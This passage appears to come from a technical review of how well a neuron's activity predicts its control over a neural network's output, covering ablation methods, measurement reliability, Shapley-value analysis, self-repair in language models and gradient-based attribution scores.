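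Other comparisons are also mixed. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their role in recalling facts, and the first layer's MLP ranked first whether activations were replaced with zero, the mean or a value from another input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in the same model. Its ranking by single ablations scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation, where guessing scores 0.5. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that the effects of mean ablation varied more than those of zero ablation in models that score other models' answers, so mean ablation isn't always the gentler method. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods in image classifiers.

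Most of these studies ablated whole components or large groups of units. The neuron circuits in Li and Subramani's study contain hundreds or thousands of neurons, and differences between individual neurons can average out in a group of that size. High correlations for circuits therefore don't show that single neurons would rank in the same order under zero and mean ablation.

### Effects below the measurement floor

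Single neurons in a large model may have effects too small to measure. Mishra ablated MLP neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and measured the change in its loss on the reasoning text. The median change from ablating one neuron was 0.000024, but numerical error alone can produce a change of about 0.0001.

Mishra estimated the floor by running the whole procedure with a sham change, one that should make no real difference, and recording how much the output changed anyway. The sham altered the numbers by about as much as rounding does. Running the network twice with no alteration wouldn't work, because a computer usually gives the same result both times. The models ran in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a more precise format should lower the floor.

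A second check splits the inputs in half, measures every neuron's effect on each half, and compares the two rankings. For single neurons, Mishra found a rank correlation of 0.059, which is close to chance. The correlation was −0.366 for groups of 3 neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. Attention heads are far easier to measure, and Huang found a split-half correlation of 0.974 for those in GPT-2 small.

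The effects of ablating single neurons also did not sum to the effect of ablating them together. Mishra took 50 groups of 100 neurons, ablated each group as a whole, and compared the result with the sum of the individual effects. The sum was negative for every group, which predicted that removing the neurons would improve the model, but ablating the whole group made the model worse in 45 of the 50 cases. The group effects were typically about a tenth the size of the sums.

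Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel out. However, if the measurements were only random noise, about half of the sums should have been positive. Fifty negative sums suggest that something pushed the measurements in the same direction. This could be a real property of the network or a small bias in the method that builds up in a sum of 100 measurements. Mishra lists attribution patching as the method for scoring neurons and reports that it failed a check against true ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.65, so errors in the estimates might explain part of the disagreement.

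Some neurons may still have measurable control despite these results. When Mishra ablated the 1% of neurons with the highest scores, the loss rose by 0.70, while ablating random groups raised it by no more than 0.085. The scores evidently contained some information about which neurons matter. A correlation over all neurons can fail to show this, because the many neurons with almost no effect dominate the ranking.

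### When a low correlation is only noise

Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.15 between activity and control across the neurons of a large model. This could mean that activity has little to do with control, or that the measurements of control are mostly noise. Random errors pull a correlation towards zero, roughly as follows:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of activity × reliability of control)

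Reliability is the correlation that one would expect between two repeats of the same measurement. The split-half correlation gives the reliability of a measurement on half of the inputs. As *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) explains, the Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability for the full set:

full reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

With Mishra's r of 0.059, the reliability of control is 0.118 / 1.059, or about 0.11. Activity is usually easy to measure, so suppose its reliability is 0.99. The square root of the product of the two reliabilities is then about 0.33, which is the correlation a researcher would observe even if activity predicted control perfectly. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.17. A significance test wouldn't detect this problem. With thousands of neurons, 0.17 would be significantly different from zero, and the researcher might report a real but weak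 relationship.

Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, recommend checking that an effect is reliable before interpreting such correlations. They treat an effect as reliable if its split-half correlation is at least 0.6 and as impossible to resolve if it is below 0.3. Below 0.3, a small correlation between the effect and another measure is no evidence that the two are unrelated. They removed part of the output of one attention head at a time and tested whether a property of the head's output predicted the effect. In the small language model Pythia-160M, the split-half correlation was 0.994 for the property but only 0.419 for the effect. The correlation between the property and the effect was 0.149, and adjusting for noise raised it to 0.231.

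Basavaraj and Kumar use the adjusted figure as a diagnostic rather than an estimate of the true correlation. The adjustment is especially risky when reliability is very low, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in that number. For Mishra's groups of three neurons, the split-half correlation was negative, so the adjusted figure cannot be calculated.

Noise doesn't explain every low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* measured how much irrelevant text changed eight language models' answers to each question in a test, and found almost no correlation between models. The measurements were reliable enough for a true correlation of 0.30 to show up as at least 0.22, so the models differed in which questions were affected. A claim that a neuron's activity doesn't predict its control over the network needs similar evidence that the measurements were reliable enough to detect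 a correlation.

A split-half correlation can also be low even without measurement error, because a neuron that matters on only a few inputs will rank high in one half and low in the other if those inputs all fall in the same half. Li and Subramani found that neurons vary in this way. They listed the most important units for each example of a task and calculated what share of them were also important in at least half of the other examples. The median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. Measuring a neuron's effect on the same input more precisely wouldn't make such neurons look consistent, but using more inputs would give a better estimate of their average effect.

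Mishra recommends measuring groups of at least 100 neurons. To test whether activity predicts control, a researcher could ablate the 100 most active neurons in a layer and compare the effect with that of ablating 100 less active ones. But the effect of ablating a group is not simply the sum of the effects of ablating each neuron, so the result would not show how much control any one neuron has.

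## Measuring control when neurons back each other up

Ablating one neuron at a time shows what each neuron does while all the others are still working. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one alone has no effect, so both look unimportant. Some researchers therefore remove neurons in many combinations and average the results. Others remove one component and measure how the components after it change.

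### Two neurons with equal activity

Suppose neurons A and B have activities a and b, both equal to 1. One network outputs min(1, a + b), and another outputs a × b. The table gives each network's output when both neurons, one neuron or neither is working, with the activity of any neuron that isn't working set to 0 (zero ablation).

| Neurons working | min(1, a + b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
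| One | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, ablating either neuron changes nothing because the other can produce the full output alone. In the second, ablating either one reduces the output to 0. The effects of ablating each neuron separately add up to 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, although both networks output 1 when intact. The neurons' activities are the same in both networks, so no measure of activity could predict the difference.

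Both patterns can occur in real networks. A single ReLU whose gate is closed when both neurons are active can make them redundant, since min(1, a + b) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The gated MLPs in many language models compute products.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a joint effort, gives A and B equal credit in both networks. To calculate it, one adds the neurons to an empty network in every possible order and averages how much each neuron raises the output when it joins. With two neurons there are two orders:

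- For min(1, a + b), the neuron that joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0.
- For a × b, the neuron that joins first adds 0 and the other adds 1.

Each neuron is first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is ½ in both networks. For n neurons, the general formula is

Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of neurons that join before i, and v(S) is the network's score when only those neurons are working. The values add up to the difference between the intact network's score and its score with every neuron removed. Interchangeable neurons receive equal values, and a neuron that never changes the score receives 0.

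With a third neuron, C, the method can divide credit unequally. If the output is c × min(1, a + b) and all three activities are 1, ablating C alone lowers the output by 1, while ablating A or B alone has no effect. A adds 1 only when it joins after C and before B, which happens in one order out of six, and the same is true of B with the roles swapped. A and B therefore have Shapley values of ⅙ each, and C has ⅔.

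An experimenter cannot infer from a neuron's Shapley value what will happen if they remove it from the intact network. In the two-neuron examples, removing a neuron with a value of ½ has no effect in one network and causes total failure in the other. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by switching off one neuron needs to know the effect of removing that neuron alone. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing responsibility among neurons that work together. Activity could predict control by one of these measures but not the other.

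### Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis

Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) estimates Shapley values by removing many combinations of neurons. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score, such as accuracy or points in a game, and a way to remove neurons, such as zero ablation.
2. Put the neurons in a random order.
3. Remove all of them and measure the score. Then restore them one at a time in that order, measuring the score after each step.
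4. Record how much the score changed when each neuron returned. This is the neuron's marginal effect, and it can be negative.
5. Repeat with new random orders and average each neuron's marginal effects.

Starting with the intact network and removing neurons in a random order gives the same result on average.

Random sampling is necessary because the number of combinations doubles with every extra neuron. A network of 19 neurons has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations, while one random order requires only 20 measurements. The sampling error equals the standard deviation of a neuron's marginal effects divided by the square root of the number of orders. For A in the two-neuron examples, the marginal effect is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.5 and the error after 1,000 orders is about 0.016. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. The model Mishra studied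 has 250,880 MLP neurons, so 1,000 orders would take about 250 million runs on every input.

MSA also has the problem of unfamiliar states. In a random order, a neuron is equally likely to return at any stage, so on average half of the other neurons are missing when the experimenter measures its effect. The network may never have operated with so many neurons missing.

The method grew out of research on brain lesions. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether single lesions are adequate even for simple neuronal systems and called for analysing multiple lesions. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) presented MSA in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, and Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) extended this kind of analysis to genes in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic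 and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. The early versions required measuring or approximating the network's performance under every combination of lesions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), from the same group, adapted MSA to larger networks. Fakhar and colleagues later used it on their time-series network, and Dixit (2025), in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, applied it to networks ranging from small classifiers to the language model Mixtral-8x7B.

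### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared MSA with single ablations in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the game Space Invaders. A second network compressed each frame into six numbers, and the playing network received the numbers for two frames at a time. The playing network had one output neuron for each of six actions, and an evolutionary algorithm chose its wiring and weights. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

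Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed one neuron at a time and had the network play 512 sets of 16 games. Removing either of two input neurons, −1 and −9, lowered the score considerably, while removing most of the others made little difference. Removing neuron 0 had almost no effect. But when they cut the connections one at a time, cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. This seems strange at first, because removing neuron 0 also removes that connection.

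Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 excites it, while an inhibitory connection to itself normally keeps its activity low, which lets the network choose other actions. If only the self-connection is cut, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player stops acting. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well restores the score, because nothing then drives neuron 0 too high. Removing neuron 0 cuts both connections, so it does no harm. Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect, after an experiment on cats in the 1960s.

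For MSA, Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, giving about 70,000 combinations of lesions. Neuron 0 now ranked first, and neuron −4 had a negative value, meaning it lowered the score on average. They used MSA to trace these results to the same two connections. Since removing neuron 0 from the intact network does almost nothing, its high value must come from its effects when other neurons are already missing.

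Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how pairs of connections interact. The interaction between elements i and j is

interaction = value of i and j as a single unit − value of i without j − value of j without i

For A and B, the interaction differs between the two networks even though their Shapley values are the same. It is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for min(1, a + b), which indicates redundancy, and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for a × b, which indicates that each neuron has an effect only when the other is working. In the game-playing network, the two connections to neuron 0 had the strongest positive interaction. This analysis used only 100 orders because it requires several rounds of MSA.

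The relation between control and activity also depended on how control was measured. For each neuron and connection, Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much its removal changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The removals that disturbed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the size of the disturbance was unrelated to the Shapley values. An experimenter who relied on single removals could therefore have taken the change in activity as confirming a ranking that MSA contradicts.

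The experiment shows that single removals can mislead even in a very small network, but it doesn't show how often they do. It used one evolved network that played poorly by human standards, and most of the difference came from one pair of connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag also stress that Shapley values don't reveal what a neuron computes. They had to record the activity of neurons −1, −4, 0 and 4 to find out why the player stopped acting.

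### Self-repair in language models

In language models, part of a behaviour often survives an ablation because later components offset the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In 2022, Wang and colleagues reported an early case in GPT-2 small. After they ablated the attention heads that copy a name to the output, other heads, which they called backup heads, did more of the copying. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was caused by dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network.

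McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters that had been through no dropout. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and used resample ablation on one layer at a time. They compared two quantities:

- The direct effect is how much the layer's own output changes the logit of the model's preferred answer, with every other layer held fixed.
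- The total effect is how much the logit changes when later layers are free to respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt the layers that follow. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

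The amount of repair depended on depth. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last layers had few layers after them that could respond. Comparing control across depths by ablation therefore also measures how much the later layers can repair, and the result could differ if an experimenter held those layers fixed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also occurs when one ablates a single attention head, across several families of models and on ordinary training text. They define it as

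self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was larger than the head's direct contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms of self-repair. One is the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. They roughly estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. In the other mechanism, individual MLP neurons partly cancel what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes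 the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

A few neurons can do much of this cancelling. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, yet on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the most important neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

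### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is present before any ablation. They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged statements true or false, and every true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. The researchers measured behaviour as the average logit of words for the correct verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one. They used only the pairs that each model judged correctly, which came to between 478 and 598 per model.

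Ahmad and colleagues began with what they call each model's core, which is one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Giving each core neuron the activity it has on the partner statement removes between 52.7% (Llama) and 56.6% (Mistral) of the model's total margin for the correct verdicts. They first noticed these neurons because their activities differed most sharply between true and false statements. A later search used only the weights to look for units that write words such as "true" and "false". It found the core neurons again, along with many units that had no effect on the verdict or worked against it.

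#### The dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement value for a core neuron on one scale. If m is the midpoint between the neuron's activities on a statement and its partner, the dose of a replacement value v is

dose = (v − m) / (actual activity − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the activity from the partner statement. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4:

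| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Activity on the partner | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation distorts this neuron's signal instead of simply removing it. It pushes the activity on the true statement past the value that indicates a false one, and it doubles the neuron's usual signal on the false statement.

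Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements. For a single pair the dose can be far from 0, because the formula divides by the difference between the two activities. When that difference is small, a mean that is only slightly off gives a large dose, which reached 5.1 in these models. Resampling from the same set of statements gives a dose near 1 if the borrowed value comes from a statement with the same verdict, and near −1 if the verdict is opposite. Some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair could therefore come from doses that varied between prompts.

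#### The straight-line law

Ahmad and colleagues then set the core to several doses and measured what later units contributed at each one. The units were MLP neurons and similar directions in attention heads and MLPs. To measure a unit's contribution E, they replaced its activity with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core adjusted there as well, and recorded how much the margin for the correct verdict fell. A positive E means that the unit supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, the contributions approximately followed a straight line:

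E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core is at its midpoint, and γ (gamma) is the strength of the unit's coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it works against that signal.

One neuron in the last layer of the Qwen model has an "own" value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, the line gives a contribution of −2.95, so the neuron strongly opposes the correct verdict. At a dose of −1, the line gives −0.63. If someone ablated the core and watched this neuron, it would appear to compensate for the loss. On this account, the neuron was already opposing the core before the ablation, and its opposition weakened as the core's signal weakened.

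Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Among MLP neurons alone, 49 of 54 did (35 counterweights and 14 relays). These proportions may not hold for neurons in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units that write words about truth and falsity. The models' pretrained versions, before instruction tuning, showed the same kind of response. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the neurons they checked, but they point out that swapping an activity, unlike deletion, does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

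If a unit passes the test, its contribution changes with the dose, but the change may not be exactly linear. To check the shape, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve predicted the same points with about a sixth of the squared error, so the law is an approximation. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off.

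A straight line also doesn't rule out true backup. In the network that outputs min(1, a + b), suppose both activities drop to 0 on the partner input. As A's activity falls from 1 to 0, B's contribution rises from 0 to 1 along the line E = 0.5 − 0.5 × dose. B therefore has a negative γ even though it never opposes A in the intact network. The stronger evidence for Ahmad and colleagues' account is that the most prominent counterweight in each model already had a negative contribution before any intervention. They accept that other units might become active only after an ablation.

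Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had found backup heads. Seven of the ten later heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five that Wang and colleagues had classified as backups. An eighth head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they controlled another head between it and the core.

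#### Predicting the coupling from the weights

The weights alone partly predicted the size of γ. For each later unit, Ahmad and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the core's write vector and the weights the unit uses to read the residual stream. They compared this similarity with those of 2,000 random units in the same layer. Across the 81 units, this wiring alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of γ. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma.

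Layer order matters as well as alignment. One neuron in the Qwen model had an alignment 14 standard deviations above that of random neurons, but it sits in the same layer as the first core neuron and in an earlier layer than the second, so it can't receive output from either of them. Its activity didn't change when Ahmad and colleagues intervened on the core.

These results support the idea that position helps to determine control, since the alignment also correlated with the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.86. But the alignment concerns a unit's incoming weights, which also determine how strongly its activity responds to the core, so it does not measure position independently of activity. An experimenter also has to identify the core before measuring the alignment.

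Ahmad and colleagues describe further limits on the claim. The alignment ranks units by the strength of their coupling but doesn't measure that strength, and it doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also misses any influence that runs through attention patterns. The four larger models were tested on only one task, which has a single true-or-false answer. The straight-line law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and many zero ablations fall outside that range.

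## Calculating a neuron's contribution without removing it

Ablating neurons one at a time takes too many runs in a large network, so researchers often use gradients to calculate each neuron's contribution to an output. A contribution is the share of the output that a method assigns to a neuron, and it combines the neuron's activity with its downstream gain. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every neuron. Some methods average the gain over a range of inputs, because the gain at a single input can be misleading.

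### Activity times gradient

The simplest method applies the product relation for linear networks to a network that may not be linear:

contribution = (a − a′) × g

As before, a is the neuron's activity and g is its downstream gain. The baseline a′ is usually 0 in image classifiers. In language models it is often the neuron's activity on a contrasting input, and the method is then called attribution patching. Han and colleagues explain that a neuron gets a high score only if its activity differs between the two inputs and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference.

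*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes a case where the local gradient fails because a unit is saturated, meaning that it has reached its maximum output. Suppose a neuron doubles its input x, so its activity is a = 2x, and the network's output is min(a, 1). When x is 1, the activity is 2 and the output is 1. A small change in the activity doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0 and the neuron appears to contribute nothing, even though zero ablation would lower the output from 1 to 0.

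The solution is to raise the input gradually from 0 to 1 and add up the neuron's effect along the way. The table shows this calculation in four equal steps, each using the gain at its midpoint.

| Input | Activity | Gain | Rise in activity during the step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

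The contributions add up to 1, which is the amount by which the output rose.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this idea in 2017 as integrated gradients, a way to measure the contribution of each input, such as a pixel. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

contribution of input i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of ∂y/∂xᵢ along the line

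Dhamdhere and colleagues extended it to hidden neurons. They used the chain rule to separate out the part of each input's effect that passes through a given neuron, and called the total the neuron's conductance:

conductance = sum over inputs i of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of (∂y/∂a × ∂a/∂xᵢ) along the line

The terms that involve the inputs add up to the rate at which the neuron's activity changes along the line. The formula therefore simplifies to the calculation in the table:

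conductance ≈ sum over steps of (gain × change in activity)

The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the output for x and the output for x′, a property called completeness. Activity times gradient has this property only in special cases, such as ReLU networks without biases. Integration is slower, however, because every step needs its own backward pass. Melander and colleagues needed 4.1 hours to process 50,000 images with ten steps, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of activity times gradient.

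Integration also changes what the score measures, because all the neurons' activities change together as the input moves along the line. The table compares four scores for neuron A in the two small networks discussed earlier, whose outputs are min(1, a + b) and a × b, with both activities equal to 1.

| Score for A | min(1, a + b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of zero ablation | 0 | 1 |
| Activity × gradient | 0 | 1 |
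| Gain integrated as both activities rise from 0 to 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |

In these networks, activity times gradient matches the effect of ablating A alone, while integration matches the Shapley value. Neither match holds in general. In the saturated network, for example, activity times gradient is 0 although ablation changes the output by 1. The table also shows that a score can differ from the effect of ablation without being inaccurate, because the method may divide credit among neurons that work together.

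An experimenter can also hold the input fixed and integrate over the activity of one neuron, as in the earlier example of the closed gate. This gives the exact effect of ablation, but each neuron needs its own series of runs, so the method takes at least as much computation as ablation.

### Comparing the scores with ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance and three other scores in Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They scored filters, or channels, each of which applies one neuron's weights at every position in the image. For each score and each of 100 images, they took the ten highest-scoring filters, switched them off one at a time, and recorded how far the logit of the predicted class fell. The table gives the correlation between each score and the fall in the logit.

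| Score | Correlation with the effect of ablation |
|---|---|
| Activity | 0.07 |
| Average gain along the line | 0.49 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Activity × gradient | 0.92 |

Activity alone predicted almost nothing, gain predicted better, and the two scores that combine activity and gain predicted best. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test is biased towards activity times gradient, because switching off one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient.

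Each correlation also covers only the filters that ranked highest on the score being tested. If the ten most active filters have similar activities, the correlation for activity can be low even if activity predicts control across the whole network. The figure of 0.07 therefore doesn't show how well activity predicts control across all 5,484 filters.

Gain alone was also a poor guide to which filters to remove. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance, the network changed its prediction after an average of 3.7 removals. Removing the ten filters with the highest average gain changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 images. One likely reason is that a filter can have a large gain but be almost inactive on a given image.

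In another test, conductance did better than activity times gradient. Dhamdhere and colleagues used each score to pick five filters, then trained a simple classifier on those filters to distinguish five kinds of image, such as different kinds of boat. Over four such tasks, the classifiers were right 68.9% of the time with filters chosen by conductance, 56.9% with activity times gradient, 48.5% with average gain and 46.5% with activity. This test measures how much information the filters carry about the class, which is not the same as their control over the output.

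### Contributions in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues calculated contributions on a much larger scale as part of a method they call CODEC ("contribution decomposition"). They ran all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set through the classifier ResNet-50 and used integrated gradients to measure how much each channel contributed to the highest logit.

The Hoyer index is 0 when all channels have equal values and 1 when only one channel is nonzero. Contributions scored higher on this index than activities at every layer examined, and their scores rose with depth. On any one image, many channels were therefore active but contributed little to the result.

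Some active channels also contributed negatively to the output, which their activity doesn't reveal. In early layers, a channel that made large positive contributions in some parts of the image usually made large negative ones elsewhere. In later layers, positive and negative contributions were less correlated, so a channel was more likely to contribute mainly for or mainly against the predicted class.

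Melander and colleagues then tested whether contributions are a better guide than activity to which channels to remove. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes data as combinations of a few recurring patterns, to find groups of channels that contribute together. For each of the 1,000 classes, they removed the most prominent channels in the group that best matched the class, and they did the same with groups based on activity. When they selected channels by contribution, they needed to remove fewer to stop the network from recognising a class. For the black widow spider class, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy and left accuracy for other classes largely unaffected.

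This experiment compares two ways of finding groups, so it doesn't show how well a single channel's contribution predicts the effect of removing it. The comparison also gave contributions an advantage. Melander and colleagues calculated them for the highest logit and kept only the positive ones when forming groups, so the contributions already contained information about the network's answer. Activity contains no information about the layers that follow, though that is also why one would expect it to be a worse guide to control.

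The results were weaker in ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. Removing an entire MLP layer lowered its performance by only about 10%, so it could make little difference which neurons in the layer were removed. Contributions still identified the important neurons better than activity did. In the deeper half of the model, removing the entries of the residual stream that were most active for a class harmed other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that these entries represent the class but work against it.

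### Routes that cancel

An active neuron can contribute little because its routes to the output are weak, or because strong routes cancel each other. To distinguish these cases, Liu and colleagues developed Complete Path Contribution, which divides a neuron's contribution among its routes. A route's contribution is the change in the input from the baseline, multiplied by the average product of the gradients along the route as the input moves in a line from the baseline to its actual value. Adding up the contributions of all routes through a neuron gives its conductance.

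Their toy network has two inputs, a and b, and one hidden neuron, c = a × b. The output is

d = a + b − c = a + b − ab

Input a affects the output directly and through c. Suppose a is 1 and b is 2, so the output is 1. The direct route has a gradient of 1 and contributes 1. The route through c has a gradient of −b, which falls from 0 to −2 as the inputs rise from zero. Its average is −1, so this route contributes −1. The two contributions cancel, so a contributes 0 in total even though it is active.

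However, setting a to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2, so a does control the output. Its gain is 1 − b, which falls from 1 to −1 along the line. The average gain is 0, but the gain at the actual input is −1. The opposite can also happen, as the first row of the table shows.

| Input | Direct route | Route through c | Contribution of a | Change in output when a is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | −½ | ½ | 0 |
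| a = 1, b = 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

A contribution of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a neuron can be removed without effect. In this network, activity times gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing neuron a at both inputs, and the integrated score does not.

Liu and colleagues also studied a network that recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons each. They looked for a neuron that was often active and usually important, but whose activity was only weakly related to its contribution, and chose neuron 13 in the first layer. On images of a 3, it was active but contributed little to the logit for 3.

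This neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 routes through the next two layers to that logit. Many of them were strong, but their positive and negative contributions almost cancelled. The routes were about as strong as those from the neuron to the logits for 9 and 8, where the net contribution was large, positive for the 9 and negative for the 8. A measure of position that added up the strengths of a neuron's routes without their signs would overrate this neuron on images of a 3, as would a measure of its activity.

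Liu and colleagues selected this neuron as an illustration, but cancellation was common when they examined all 128 neurons in the first layer with every combination of digit and logit. Some neurons with small contributions had strong routes that cancelled each other out, while others had only weak routes.

For neuron 13, the calculated net contributions closely matched the effects of actual interventions. Liu and colleagues gave the neuron the activity it has on a black image, which was also their baseline, and measured the effect on each logit for each digit. They found little of the disagreement seen in the toy network.

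The choice of baseline can matter, though. When Liu and colleagues replaced the black image with a grey one or with the average of all the images, almost all of the neuron's routes changed sign on a few images. On these images, the neuron was more active than on one baseline and less active than on the other.

### Finding neurons in language models

Gradient scores are harder to use in transformers because normalisation and multiplication distort them. Arora and colleagues used relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies activity by gradient in a simplified version of the model. For each input, RelP treats the attention pattern, the normalisation factors and part of the SiLU function as constants.

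It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals together. For example, if y = x × x and x is 3, the output is 9, but x times its gradient is 3 × 6 = 18. Halving the gradient gives 9. With these changes, the scores have the completeness property and need only one backward pass.

Arora and colleagues tested the scores on subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They scored MLP neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested the highest-scoring ones on 40 other pairs. The test replaced all the other MLP neurons with their mean activities and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

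faithfulness = (preference with the chosen neurons intact − preference with all ablated) / (preference of the full model − preference with all ablated)

A value of 1 means the chosen neurons preserve the whole preference. About 200 neurons were enough for a value close to 1, where the same neuron at two tokens counts as two. Ablating these neurons removed almost all of the preference. Integrated gradients with ten steps needed more neurons to match these results.

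This shows that gradient scores can find a small group of neurons with a great deal of control, but not that each neuron in the group matters. Arora and colleagues tested smaller sets on questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 high-scoring neurons, sorted them into six clusters by what they appeared to represent, and multiplied each cluster's activity by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every cluster except one, whose neurons seemed to represent the idea of a state. The scores measured contributions to the sum of the five highest logits, so a neuron could score highly without being able to change which answer came first.

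Scaling the activity of a single neuron associated with naming capitals could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) treat RelP scores only as hypotheses about which neurons matter. They mean-ablated high-scoring neurons to see whether the model needed them to choose the right verb, and swapped the neurons' activities between singular and plural sentences to see whether this could reverse the choice. In the language model Pythia-1B, 18 neurons and one attention head accounted for most of the agreement behaviour.

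### When to check a score by ablation

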